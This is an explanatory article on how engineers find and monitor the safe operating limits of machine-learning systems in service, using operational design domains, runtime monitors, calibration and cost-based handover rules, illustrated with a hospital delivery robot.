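# Finding an AI system's safe operating limits while it is in use

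## What is a safe operating limit, and why can it not be settled at design time?

A safe operating limit marks the conditions, actions or degree of independence beyond which a system's risk is no longer acceptable. A crane, for example, has a maximum load, and an airliner has a maximum crosswind for landing. Engineers set these limits before the machine enters service, and a trained operator keeps it within them. Both steps are harder for systems that rely on machine learning, in which software learns its behaviour from examples instead of written rules. Designers cannot list in advance every condition in which such a system will fail, and often nobody is at the controls to notice when one arises. Some of the limits therefore have to be learned from experience in use.

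Testing can measure a system's failure rate, but how much failure is acceptable is partly a social judgement. Koopman and Widen (2024) explain in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that, under the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262, risk is the probability of harm combined with its severity, and whether a risk is reasonable depends on society's moral standards.

Limits take three forms. Limits on conditions set where and when a system may work, such as on motorways in daylight. Limits on actions set what it may do. For example, a drone might be allowed to photograph a roof but not to land on it. Limits on autonomy set how much it may do without a person. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) describes three degrees of human involvement and links the choice among them to the risk of the decision. A human in the loop approves individual decisions, a human on the loop watches and can intervene,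 and a human in command decides whether and how to use the system. Tightening one form of limit can make it safe to loosen another. A machine that is unsafe at some speed when alone may be safe at that speed with an attendant beside it.

### A delivery robot in a hospital

Some hospitals use robots to carry medicines from the pharmacy to the wards. *Impact of smart and digital transformation on pharmacy intravenous admixture services* describes one that travels at 2.0 m/s along preprogrammed routes, carrying deliveries for four departments. *Laser-Based People Detection and Obstacle Avoidance for a Hospital Transport Robot* reports trials of another in a 2,000-bed hospital whose corridors and halls are crowded at certain times. One speed limit for the whole building would be too fast in some places or needlessly slow in others. *Speed Maps* (2021) gave an indoor robot limits of 1.5, 0.5 and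 0.15 m/s in different zones. In a corridor test with a bystander hidden round a corner, this robot slowed before the turn and left the person more room than a robot with a single limit of 1.0 m/s. It also arrived sooner, in 28 seconds rather than 29.1.

The physics behind such a limit is simple. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) proves a condition for safety around stationary obstacles that links the robot's speed to the distance of the nearest obstacle, its acceleration, its braking and the time between its controller's decisions. For a robot that holds its speed steady between decisions, the condition reduces to

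d > vε + v²/(2b)

where d is the distance to the obstacle, v the speed, ε the longest time between decisions and b the deceleration under braking. Take invented figures for the hospital robot: a speed of 1.5 m/s, 0.1 seconds between decisions, braking of 1 m/s² on a dry floor and half that on a wet one. A new laser scanner detects a person's legs at 3 metres, and a scratched one at 1.5 metres.

| Floor | Scanner | Distance needed to stop | Distance at which the scanner detects a person | Outcome |
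|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | New | 1.28 m | 3.0 m | Stops in time |
| Wet | New | 2.40 m | 3.0 m | Stops in time |
| Dry | Scratched | 1.28 m | 1.5 m | Stops in time |
| Wet | Scratched | 2.40 m | 1.5 m | Hits the person |

On a wet floor with a scratched scanner, the robot has to stay below about 1.17 m/s. Crowding lowers the limit further. If somebody steps out from behind a trolley half a metre ahead, the safe speed on the wet floor is about 0.65 m/s. That figure assumes the person stands still, so the safe speed is lower if they are walking towards the robot. Wet floors, scratched scanners and crowding are part of the system's context, which means the features of a situation that change how well the system performs.

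Anyone with the right numbers could compute the limit, but those numbers vary from hour to hour and nobody has all of them beforehand. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026), for example, simulates robot deliveries using an assumed reference speed of 54 metres a minute (0.9 m/s) and explores values from 35 to 75. It states that its travel-time distributions are also assumptions, not measurements from robots.

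### The operational design domain

Engineers record the conditions in which they design a system to work safely, such as roads, weather and speeds, as its operational design domain (ODD). The idea comes from driverless cars, and aviation regulators have since adopted it. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, separates the domain, which may contain infinitely many situations, from its specification, which is a finite list of statements. His example has three statements: motorways only, no pedestrians, and no more than 60 km/h. A vehicle is inside its ODD when its sensor readings satisfy all the statements.

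A finite list of factors leaves some out. Shakeri points out that under the simplest reading, which he calls the permissive assumption, a specification allows every value of any factor it does not mention. If the hospital robot's specification covers corridor width and crowding but omits floor wetness, a flooded corridor is within bounds.

In *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, Koopman and Fratrik drew on their experience of autonomous-vehicle projects to try to compile a complete list of operating conditions. Official guidance at the time named road type, geography, speed, weather and "other domain constraints". They found that these other constraints included surface friction, uncooperative people, badly distributed cargo, stale maps, street festivals and smashed insects on a sensor, and they called their own list almost certainly incomplete. They also warned against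 dismissing a combination of factors as unlikely, because a large fleet encounters unlikely events often. If an event happens once in a million trips, a fleet of three hundred delivery robots, each making ten trips a day, would encounter it about once a year.

More diligence would reduce the number of omissions, but some would remain. Koopman and Widen suggest that hazards on public roads may be heavy-tailed, meaning that much of the total risk may come from a very large number of rare dangers. The people who assemble the training data also fail to notice some hazards. If few people in the data wear yellow, a perception system may fail to recognise a construction worker in yellow as a person, and no designer would have thought to write "yellow clothing" into the ODD. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) go further in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*,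 writing that in most cases engineers use machine learning precisely because they cannot specify the operating domain well.

Even a full list of factors would not settle the limit, because factors interact. In the table above, the wet floor and the scratched scanner are each harmless alone. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) cites a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode that required four conditions at once: a white truck, a brightly lit sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car. There are too many combinations to check one by one, since even thirty yes-or-no factors yield more than a billion.

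The limit also changes after the design is finished. Scanners get scratched, wheels wear, and software updates change how the system responds to situations it used to handle. The surroundings change too, sometimes because of the machine's own work. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) gives the example of a cultivator, which turns a stubble field into a cultivated one as it passes.

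One response is to derive the ODD from recorded operation instead of from expert lists, as Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) do in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*. Their method gives each recorded state a zone of influence that fades with distance, and it admits a new condition when the combined influence of the recorded states passes a threshold. They tested it on the vertical and horizontal parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose true domain was known, using 622,110 and 385,925 recorded states respectively. More than 99% of the test conditions it admitted belonged to the domain. But at the calibrated threshold, it recognised only 59% of the conditions in the vertical domain and 46% of those in the horizontal one, because the records contained no states from large parts of either.

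That caution is tolerable. A worse problem, which Christensen and colleagues acknowledge, is that the method includes conditions because they are common in the data, even if operating in them is unsafe. Suppose the hospital robot has crossed wet floors with a scratched scanner a thousand times at 1.5 m/s and by luck met nobody. A domain built from its records would include the combination that will one day injure someone.

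### Known and unknown conditions

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) covers hazards caused by gaps in the specification or limits of the technology, rather than by broken parts. It sorts scenarios into four areas, which Rueß and Burton list as known safe, known unsafe, unknown safe and unknown unsafe. For the hospital robot, an empty dry corridor with a new scanner is known safe, and full speed through a crowded lobby is known unsafe. The wet floor with the scratched scanner is unknown unsafe until someone does the calculation or the robot hits someone. Unknown safe conditions are only inconvenient, because the robot moves slowly through a wing where it could have gone faster.

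*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic* (2024) explains that the standard requires developers to evaluate the risk from known scenarios explicitly and, for unknown ones, to show by statistical testing that the remaining risk is low enough. Koopman and Widen doubt that this can always be done before release. They note that the standard allows for later improvement but still assumes that the vehicle's risk is acceptable on the day of release, which a heavy tail of rare hazards may make impossible. They point to another standard, UL 4600, which allows for substantial uncertainty at release and requires developers to track safety indicators in the field.

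In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid question whether a system is safe even in the conditions its operational design domain (ODD) covers. People write an ODD in human terms such as fog, rain and road markings, but a neural network receives arrays of numbers and can fail in conditions that people don't find hard. The paper shows a picture of street art on a building that an image-recognition network labelled as a bus. A person writing an ODD would not list murals as a hazard, and a road with a mural beside it would pass every check for weather, light and road type. Ryan and McDermid think that tightening the written domain or adding test cases closes only a few gaps and may create false confidence. They propose examining the trained model to find the domain in which it really works, but are unsure how feasible this is.

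Dario and colleagues define the mismatch more exactly by distinguishing three regions: the written ODD, the range of the training data, and the model scope, which is the set of inputs on which the model is accurate enough. A model can succeed on inputs unlike its training data and fail on inputs that resemble it. So a robot may be inside its written ODD, in surroundings like those it trained on, and still be past its safe operating limit. That limit depends on the model scope, which the specification does not show.

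### Provable envelopes, circuit breakers and dynamic envelopes

*Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes* (Manheim, 2018) compares three ways to restrain an AI system when designers cannot set its safe limit in advance and people are too slow to check every decision.

A provable safety envelope restricts the system to a region where disaster can be proved impossible. Manheim's example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for driverless cars under which a car keeps far enough back to stop even if the car ahead brakes as hard as physically possible. If every car obeys the rules, none collides, and the rules leave the software's other driving decisions unrestricted. The stopping-distance condition for the hospital robot is an envelope of the same kind. The guarantee holds only where the dynamics are fully known, so a proof that assumes a dry floor does not guarantee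 that the robot will stop in time on a wet one.

A circuit breaker needs no model. Financial exchanges halt trading when prices move by more than a set amount, whatever the cause. A hospital could likewise have the robot stop after three emergency brakings in a minute. The rule is easy to implement and can prevent a catastrophe, but it gives weak assurance because a lot of harm can happen without triggering it.

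Manheim proposed a dynamic safety envelope as a middle way. Automated tools, possibly with human help, assess the current context and set the bounds within which the fast system may act. People then revise the bounds at human speed as circumstances change, without having to approve each action. He illustrated this with a system that detects propaganda bots on a social network and bans their accounts. If the system learns from live data, an opponent can run bots whose messages train it to ban innocent accounts of the opponent's choosing. A statistical test for sudden changes in the bots' behaviour could detect the shift. The system would then stop and wait for review, or keep the suspect messages out of its training data until a person had checked them. The envelope could also limit which types of account the system may suspend without human review.

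An opponent who changes the bots' behaviour slowly enough might never set off that test. Manheim called the idea a stop-gap and wrote that, to his knowledge, no system of this class existed. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) moves towards one with a framework in which engineers prove a family of envelopes safe beforehand, and the system selects among them at runtime as it learns about its surroundings. This recovers some of the rigour of a provable envelope, provided the family covers the real situation. Rueß and Burton, who also hold that envelopes need continual adjustment, wrote in 2022 that engineers still knew very little about how to construct them systematically.

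### The basic cycle

Keeping a system within its limits during operation involves detecting when it reaches a known limit and discovering where unknown limits lie. Detection compares current conditions with a specification. For example, if the robot's specification rules out wet floors, the robot stops when a sensor registers water. Shakeri's ODD monitoring is detection in this sense. Discovery requires evidence about outcomes, such as a record of how far the robot slid on each floor. Even a perfect detector cannot discover a limit, because it can only apply those that somebody has already written down.

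Most methods for doing both follow one cycle. The system starts within a narrow safe set, meaning the conditions or actions that the evidence so far certifies as safe at a stated confidence. For the robot, this might be 0.5 m/s in one quiet, dry corridor. While the system works, a runtime monitor checks for signs that it is near or past a limit. The monitor can make two kinds of error. In a missed alarm, it does not signal when the system is past its limit, and in a false alarm, it signals when the system is not. Where the risk allows, the system also probes, deliberately trying conditions or actions near the known limit, such as 0.6 m/s in the same corridor, to learn where the true limit is.

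When the monitor signals trouble, the system either switches to a fallback, which is a simpler behaviour such as stopping or returning to base, or passes the decision to a person, which is called handover or escalation. Both carry risk. Koopman and Widen observe that robotaxis that stopped for safety have blocked emergency crews. They also observe that a system needs an acceptable response even when it leaves its ODD without warning, as in a cloudburst on a day with a sunny forecast. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) adds that vehicles in operation must recover full function once the cause of trouble has passed, and must record and report any situation that nobody had tested.

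Those records are the evidence for widening or narrowing the limit. They are useful only if the system's stated confidence is calibrated, meaning that nine in ten of the tasks to which it gives a 90% chance of success do succeed. The records also go out of date. After a distribution shift, which is a change in the situations the system meets, past performance no longer predicts future performance, and the limit may have to shrink. The cycle also cannot correct an irreversible error, one whose harm cannot be undone. A robot that clips a door frame at 0.6 m/s produces a useful data point, but if it knocks down a frail patient and breaks their hip, lowering the speed limit that afternoon will not repair the injury.

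## How can a system tell that it is near its limit?

No sensor can measure risk directly, so a runtime monitor has to measure something that tends to accompany danger. A hospital robot, for example, cannot measure the chance that it will hit someone in the next ten seconds, but its monitor can check for water on the floor, a laser scan unlike any in the training data, low confidence in the model's output, or a pattern that preceded collisions in simulation. Each of these signals misses some dangers and raises some false alarms.

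### Checking conditions against the written domain

The simplest monitor compares measurements with the bounds in the written ODD. Its rules are short enough for an engineer to read and a regulator to check. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes flight tests of such a monitor on a drone standing in for an air taxi. A neural network searched images from a downward-facing camera for mannequins representing people on the ground. The ODD limited the drone to a mapped area of an airfield, heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds of up to 10 m/s and camera tilts within 10 degrees.

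The team made twelve flights, some deliberately outside these bounds, and labelled 587 of the images by hand. Across all of these images, 74% of the network's detections were correct, and it found 51% of the targets. On images taken within the bounds on height, speed and tilt, the figures rose to 96% and 87%. Three simple measurements therefore separated good conditions from bad ones fairly well. The monitor could not flag the 13% of targets that the network still missed within the bounds, because those images satisfied every rule.

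A system also needs a way to measure the conditions its rules cover. Dario and colleagues wrote an operational design domain (ODD) for a vision-based landing system. The ODD excluded fog and rain, but their monitor checked only the aircraft's position and attitude because their data contained no weather readings.

### Drawing the boundary from recorded data

Where experts cannot write the bounds, a monitor can use a domain derived from records. In the method of Christensen and colleagues, a function called a kernel, which equals 1 at the record itself, sets how each record's influence fades with distance. For a recorded state i, the closeness of a new state x is

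αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ Σₖ (xₖ − xᵢₖ)² / wᵢₖ²)

where k runs over the measured quantities, such as speed or height, and wᵢₖ is the width of the zone of influence in each. The overall score combines the contributions of all N records:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) (1 − α₂(x)) … (1 − α_N(x))

Suppose the hospital robot has records at 0.4 and 0.6 m/s, each with a width of 0.1 m/s. At 0.5 m/s each record contributes 0.61, and the overall score is 0.85. At 0.8 m/s the overall score is 0.14. With a threshold of 0.5, 0.5 m/s is inside the domain and 0.8 m/s is outside. The method sets the widths from the spacing of the data. Records with close neighbours get large widths, which fill the gaps between them, while an isolated record gets a small width, so that a single odd reading does not add a large region to the domain.

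The method chooses the threshold by scoring records that it kept out of the construction. With 99 such records and a tolerance of 10%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. A future state drawn from the same source then has at most a 10% chance of falling below it. This guarantee limits false alarms but not missed alarms, and it covers only states that resemble the records.

The aircraft collision-avoidance test described earlier shows how much that last condition matters. For each of the system's two parts, the team generated a million test conditions, half spread evenly over a range slightly larger than the true domain and half placed near recorded states. Admitting every condition would have been correct 79% of the time for the vertical part and 74% for the horizontal part, so the method's near-perfect precision was an improvement. However, the method excluded about half of the valid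 conditions despite a tolerance of 10%, because the guarantee does not cover regions without records.

The team also tested whether the method could leave a hole in the middle of the domain. They removed all vertical-system records in which the aircraft were within 300 feet of each other in height and within eight seconds of their closest approach. A convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the remaining records, wrongly admitted 55% of test conditions from the hole. The kernel method admitted 4.2%. That fell to 0.55% once the team supplied records from the hole as examples to exclude, and the method shrank the zones around them. This correction works only at the examples supplied, so somebody must already know that the region is dangerous.

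Because the score declines smoothly, a monitor can issue a mild warning before a serious one. But the score is not a probability of safety. The calibrated threshold for the vertical system was 0.992, so a state scoring 0.98 counted as outside the domain. In an artificial five-dimensional example, a threshold of 0.5 accepted 86% of the conditions outside the true domain.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

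An out-of-distribution detector compares the model's input with its training data and needs no list of conditions. In the drone tests, Torens and colleagues calculated four properties of each image: brightness, colour saturation, entropy (a measure of how varied the grey levels are) and the proportion made up of edges. They fitted a curve to the values in the training images and looked for a cut-off beyond which there was too little data to trust the network.

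On the last flight, the team put three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate blur. Brightness, saturation and entropy were much the same as on other flights, so a detector using only those three properties could hardly have detected the blur. The edge measure separated the images completely: it never exceeded 0.01 with the taped lens and never fell below 0.1 in the comparison images. However, the team knew which fault to look for, so this test doesn't show how well a detector would handle unplanned faults in service.

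Such measures respond to covariate shift, a change in appearance caused by factors such as weather, lighting or a dirty lens. They are worse at detecting semantic shift, a change in what the scene contains. For example, a patient on crutches may be new to the hospital robot's person detector without changing the brightness of the image. Detecting semantic shift requires a method that can interpret the scene, usually another learned model with its own limits.

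### Unfamiliar inputs and failing models

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that unfamiliar inputs and model errors overlap too loosely for unfamiliarity to be a reliable warning. A detector can score very well at recognising unfamiliar inputs and still give a false impression of safety, so the paper proposes judging monitors by how many of the model's errors they catch. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adds that the finished model often gets some of its own training examples wrong, even though these are as familiar as an input can be.

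The landing experiment by Dario and colleagues can be used to measure how loose the match is. Their model had to locate the runway in 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways absent from its training data. It made an error on 20.2% of the images under a strict standard, which counted an error whenever the overlap between the predicted and true outlines was less than 70% of their combined area.

The team then applied three monitors. An ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude. An input monitor compared each image with the training data on the same four properties used in the drone tests. A model monitor read values from the layer just before the model's output and rejected those outside the ranges recorded for correct detections. The following rates can be calculated from the paper's results, which are given as shares of all images.

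| Monitor | Model errors caught | Correct results rejected | Errors among rejected images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 23% | 20% | 22% |
| Input | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Model | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 24% |

The ODD and input monitors did barely better than rejecting images at random, which would also yield about 20% errors among the rejected images. The model was wrong on 21.5% of the images that the input monitor rejected and on 19.9% of those it accepted as familiar. On these ordinary images, then, familiarity in the four properties was almost no help in predicting whether the model was right.

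The paper treats the gain from combining the three monitors as evidence that they catch different kinds of error. That may be true, but together they caught 48% of errors, slightly less than the 51% expected from three unrelated monitors with the same detection rates. The team concludes that the monitors reject too many good results for use in safety-critical systems.

Models also succeed on strange inputs. When the team added heavy artificial fog to the images, the model still got 71% of them right, and the input monitor rejected 94% of those correct results.

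*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that a model's prediction is still untrustworthy and worth flagging if it is right only by coincidence. For example, a jammed laser scanner that always reports a clear corridor is right whenever the corridor is empty.

The disagreement is partly about what the alarm is for. If the system only has to decide whether to discard one prediction, rejecting a correct one only does harm. But the error rate in fog matters more than any single result when the system has to decide whether to keep operating in fog. In the landing test, the error rate was 29% in foggy images and 20% in clear ones. Fog could therefore be beyond the safe operating limit even though the model gets most foggy images right. The input monitor would be a poor way to establish this, because it detects fog but doesn't measure the error rate.

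### Monitoring the model's own uncertainty

Other monitors examine what the model does with an input. The ones that need the least computation use the confidence score that many models produce with each answer, and reject answers that score below a threshold. An ensemble runs several separately trained models and treats disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. Consistency checks look for outputs that make no physical sense, such as a runway that vanishes in one video frame and returns in the next.

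These monitors can respond to difficulties that no one wrote into the ODD, but they have trouble with confident mistakes because neural networks often give high confidence scores to wrong answers. Members of an ensemble can also agree on the same error, particularly if they learned from the same data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that ensembles and Bayesian methods, which estimate how unsure a model is about its own parameters, become worse at separating familiar from unfamiliar inputs as the amount of familiar training data grows. A developer who gathers more data to improve the model may therefore weaken its monitor. Language models can also state their confidence in words, but these statements may be as badly calibrated as any other score.

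*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes monitoring the model's internal features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to meaningful parts of the scene. Researchers first identify the features on which the model's output depends. If those features are absent when the model processes an image, the monitor discards the output, even if the image looks normal and the output has high confidence. In the hospital robot, the monitor would reject "corridor clear" if the network had not detected the floor or the walls. The check depends on researchers having found the right features, and a model could still go wrong when all of them are present.

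### Learning to predict failure

A monitor can also learn directly from failures. This is useful for a black-box component, one whose workings and training data are unavailable to the people who have to make it safe. Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, describe the process for TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing neural network that estimates from a wing-mounted camera how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centreline of the runway. A controller uses the estimate to steer. The process has six steps:

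1. Engineers list features of the surroundings that might affect the network, such as the time of day, cloud, rain and the aircraft's starting position, and give a range for each.
2. Software draws combinations from those ranges, and a flight simulator runs the aircraft with TaxiNet in control. The team used 500 simulations.
3. A program checks each run against a safety requirement. Here the aircraft had to come within 2.5 metres of the centreline in ten seconds and stay there.
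4. The engineers remove information that only the simulator has, along with any measurement that would be unreliable in service. They then cut the remaining record into short windows.
5. The program labels each window according to what happened afterwards. It skipped five time steps and marked the window safe if the aircraft met the requirement in at least eight of the next ten.
6. A learning algorithm fits a monitor to the labelled windows. The team chose a decision tree, a series of simple tests that an engineer can read, and weighted the training so that the tree would miss fewer dangerous situations at the price of more false alarms.

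The first monitor used only the weather, the time of day and the starting position. It raised most of its alarms on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's shadow fell in view of the camera and confused TaxiNet. The method found this limit without a rule about shadows.

But the aircraft still left the runway in many simulations, near the markers 1,000 feet along it. Long black skid marks covered the centreline there, and the monitor had no data on them. The team added skid marks as a feature and lengthened the window to ten time steps so that the monitor could distinguish a long stretch of marks from a harmless patch. On the long stretch, the new monitor switched to a stand-in for manual control, and the aircraft returned to the centre. The paper's example runs show that the method can find such limits, but its reliability is unclear because the paper gives no rates of missed or false alarms.

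Engineers can automate part of this repair through counterexample-guided refinement. They simulate the system with and without a candidate monitor, searching for cases where the monitor misses a failure or raises a false alarm. They add these counterexamples to the training data, fit a new monitor, and search again. This process can correct a badly placed boundary between features the monitor already measures, but it can't add a missing feature. Without data on skid marks, for example, two windows with identical measurements may lead to different outcomes, and refitting can only trade false alarms against missed failures.

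The guarantees for such monitors are statistical. With enough simulations, the monitor will probably be right in most situations, provided that the situations it meets in use are distributed like the simulated ones. Concentrating the search on failures finds them faster but departs from that distribution, which weakens the guarantee.

### Why most alarms are false when danger is rare

Suppose a monitor detects 95% of the moments when a system is past its limit and raises a false alarm in 5% of the others. If the system is past its limit in 1 moment in 1,000, most people would expect an alarm to be right far more often than it is. The share of alarms that are true is

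dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

where d is the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and p the proportion of moments past the limit. Here the result is 0.00095 / (0.00095 + 0.04995), or about 0.019. Only about 2 alarms in 100 are true.

A hospital robot's monitor that runs once a second makes 36,000 checks in ten hours. Suppose the robot is past its limit in 36 of those seconds, and the monitor catches about 34 of them. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, it would also raise about 1,800 false alarms, or one every 20 seconds, and staff would soon ignore it or switch it off. The false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.1% for half of the alarms to be true.

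The absence of an alarm is much more informative, because it means the chance that the robot is past its limit falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 19,000. The monitor still misses about two dangerous seconds a day. How many false alarms are worth accepting to catch them depends on how serious each kind of error is.

This arithmetic also affects how to read test results. Researchers usually test monitors on data with plenty of failures, because rare failures would take too long to collect. In the landing experiment, where the model failed on a fifth of the images, 24% of the combined monitor's alarms were true. If the model failed on one image in 1,000 and the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about one alarm in 800 would be true.

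Waiting for two alarms in a row can raise the share of alarms that are true, but it uses up time in which the robot could have been braking. If the monitor's errors were independent from one second to the next, and the robot stayed past its limit for both seconds, that share would rise from 2% to 27%. The real gain is smaller because errors tend to persist. For example, a reflection on a polished floor that triggers a false alarm is usually still there a second later.

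### Warning time

Even an accurate alarm doesn't help if it comes too late. On the wet floor described earlier, the hospital robot needs 2.4 metres and about 3.1 seconds to stop from 1.5 m/s. With a scratched scanner, it doesn't detect a person until they are 1.5 metres away, a distance it covers in one second. A monitor triggered by this detection cannot prevent the collision, but one that detects the water as the robot enters the corridor may give it half a minute to slow down.

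Changes in conditions often come before a failure, while odd outputs tend to appear when the model is already failing. Monitors that measure conditions therefore tend to warn earlier, but they also raise more false alarms, because most risky conditions, such as a wet corridor, don't lead to a failure. Torfah and colleagues recommend choosing how far ahead a learned monitor must predict according to how long the contingency plan takes. A robot that can stop in three seconds needs less warning than an aircraft that must hand control to a pilot, so its monitor has an easier task.

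Several warning levels can make the choice easier. In the drone tests, the monitor for the permitted flight area gave one signal when the drone approached the boundary and another when the drone crossed it. The first signal can trigger a minor precaution, such as slowing down, and the second can trigger the fallback.

### When the monitor fails along with the system

Engineers want the monitor's errors to be independent of the system's. If the system goes past its limit in 1 moment in 1,000 and the monitor misses 5% of those moments at random, an undetected failure occurs once in 20,000 moments. If half of the failures have a cause that also stops the monitor from detecting them, that rate rises to about 1 in 1,900. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault makes both the system and its safeguard fail.

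In the landing experiment, the model made errors on 82% of the images under heavy artificial noise. The monitor that read the model's internal values caught only 6% of these errors and rejected 46% of the correct results. The model was wrong more often on images the monitor accepted (89%) than on those it rejected (36%). Dario and colleagues attribute the weakness to the monitor's close ties to the model, which make it sensitive to whatever disturbs the model. The monitor's reliance on the runways the model detects may also contribute, since it may have nothing to examine when the model misses the runway altogether.

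The input monitor used the same images but did not depend on the model, and it rejected every heavily noisy image. Sharing a camera did no harm in that case because the noise was visible in the image statistics. Sharing a sensor is more dangerous when the sensor fails to record the hazard. If the hospital robot uses its scratched laser scanner to judge how crowded a corridor is, it will count too few people just when it is least able to avoid them. For TaxiNet, Torfah and colleagues suggest basing the monitor on the weather and the time of day rather than on the camera images or the network's output.

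Even with separate sensors, a monitor keeps any blind spots that come from its designers. The first TaxiNet monitor did not use the camera, but it still missed the skid marks because nobody had included them among its features. A monitor trained in simulation also cannot learn about hazards that the simulator leaves out.

A shared computer or power supply can also make a system and its monitors fail together. In the drone tests, height, speed and position came from instruments separate from the camera, but the neural network that detected people ran on the same onboard computer as its monitors, so a crash of that computer would have stopped them all. Torens and colleagues left independent hardware, which matters for certification, outside the scope of their tests.

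## When should the system act, and when should it hand over?

If a monitor estimates that the next action has a 2% chance of going wrong, whether the system should go ahead still depends on how bad a mistake would be and how much of a burden it would be to involve a person.

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that an action is wrong, c_w the cost of a wrong action, and c_l the cost of a handover, which is mainly the labour of whoever takes the decision instead. If a correct action costs nothing, acting costs p × c_w on average, while handing over always costs c_l. Acting is therefore cheaper only when

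p < c_l / c_w

Suppose the hospital robot must work out which ward a medicine is for. Asking a nurse takes $5 worth of time, and a delivery to the wrong ward costs $5,000 in delayed treatment. The robot should act alone only if the probability of error is below 0.1%. At 0.2% it should ask, because acting would cost $10 on average. If a wrong delivery cost only $50, the robot could accept an error probability of up to 10%.

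The rule goes back to Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that may decline to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that a system can apply the rule without an exact value for p, as long as it can determine which side of the threshold p is on.

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove that any systematic bias in a system's estimate of its own accuracy, in either direction, raises expected cost. An underconfident system asks too often, and an overconfident one acts when it should ask. Even a small bias matters when the threshold is strict. If the robot overstates its chance of success by one percentage point, it will act on some deliveries with a 1.1% chance of error, each with an expected loss of $55.

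The rule also assumes that the person always decides correctly. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) drops this assumption for a junior AI agent that can refer its task to a senior one. If the helper is right with probability q, the expected loss from handing over is c_l + (1 − q)c_w, and the threshold rises to c_l/c_w + (1 − q). With a nurse who is right 99.5% of the time, the robot should act alone whenever its error probability is below 0.6%.

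The harm from asking a person or from making a mistake is hard to quantify. The fortieth question of a shift is worse than the first if staff have begun to answer without reading. If designers treat an irreversible injury as infinitely bad, the risk threshold falls to zero and the robot never acts alone, so someone has to choose a finite figure.

### Checking calibration at one error in a thousand

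A threshold of 0.1% is useful only if the system's confidence is calibrated at that level. Checking this requires labelled cases, which are past decisions where someone has established the right answer. If the true error rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases would be 0.999ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% at n = 2,995, so we need that many cases without an error to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. A single error among them raises the number needed to about 4,740.

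| Cost of a wrong action (handover costs $5) | Highest acceptable error probability | Error-free cases needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 10% | 29 |
| $500 | 1% | 299 |
| $5,000 | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| $50,000 | 0.01% | 29,956 |
| $500,000 | 0.001% | 299,572 |

A system with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would probably fail this test, because it would have only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 cases without an error. The test can count only cases in which the system was at least 99.9% confident, because its record on harder decisions doesn't show whether it is calibrated at that level. If one delivery in ten qualifies, the hospital needs about 30,000 deliveries, which would take a single robot making ten trips a day about eight years.

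### Setting the threshold from past errors

Conformal methods use a system's past errors to decide how much confidence is enough, rather than taking its stated confidence at face value. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing them in the late 1990s, and Christensen and colleagues used the same procedure to choose the threshold for their domain score.

Suppose a language model on the robot reads each delivery note and assigns a confidence to every ward. The hospital looks up the confidence that the model gave to the correct ward on each of 99 past notes. As with the domain score, a tolerance of 10% puts the threshold at the tenth-lowest value, say 0.22. When a new note arrives, the robot lists every ward with a confidence of at least 0.22, and this list is called a prediction set. If the set contains exactly one ward, the robot goes there. Otherwise it asks a nurse.

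The correct ward will be missing from the list at most 10% of the time. To see why, rank the new note together with the 99 old ones by the system's confidence in the correct ward. The new note is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, and its correct ward is missing only if the note is among the ten lowest. This argument assumes that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that the old and new cases were equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent draws from one unchanging source meet this condition, but notes written before and after the hospital renames its wards do not.

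The error limit holds regardless of the model's quality. If the model's confidence scores are poor, the lists get longer and the robot asks more often.

However, the 10% applies to all notes, including those the robot hands over. If it hands over 80% of them, all the errors could fall among the other 20%, and half of the deliveries it makes on its own could go to the wrong ward. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) gives a limit on the error rate among the cases a system acts on, which is closer to what the cost rule requires. It claims no protection against changes in the data.

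Basic conformal prediction also treats every error alike. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend it to losses of different sizes. Their method chooses the least cautious threshold for which

(total loss on past cases + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of past cases, B the largest possible loss and α the acceptable average loss. In effect, the formula adds one imaginary case with the worst possible outcome. To keep the average loss from wrong deliveries to $5 a note when the worst case is $5,000, the hospital needs at least 999 past notes without a loss. One $50 mistake among them raises the minimum to 1,009, and one $5,000 mistake raises it to 1,999.

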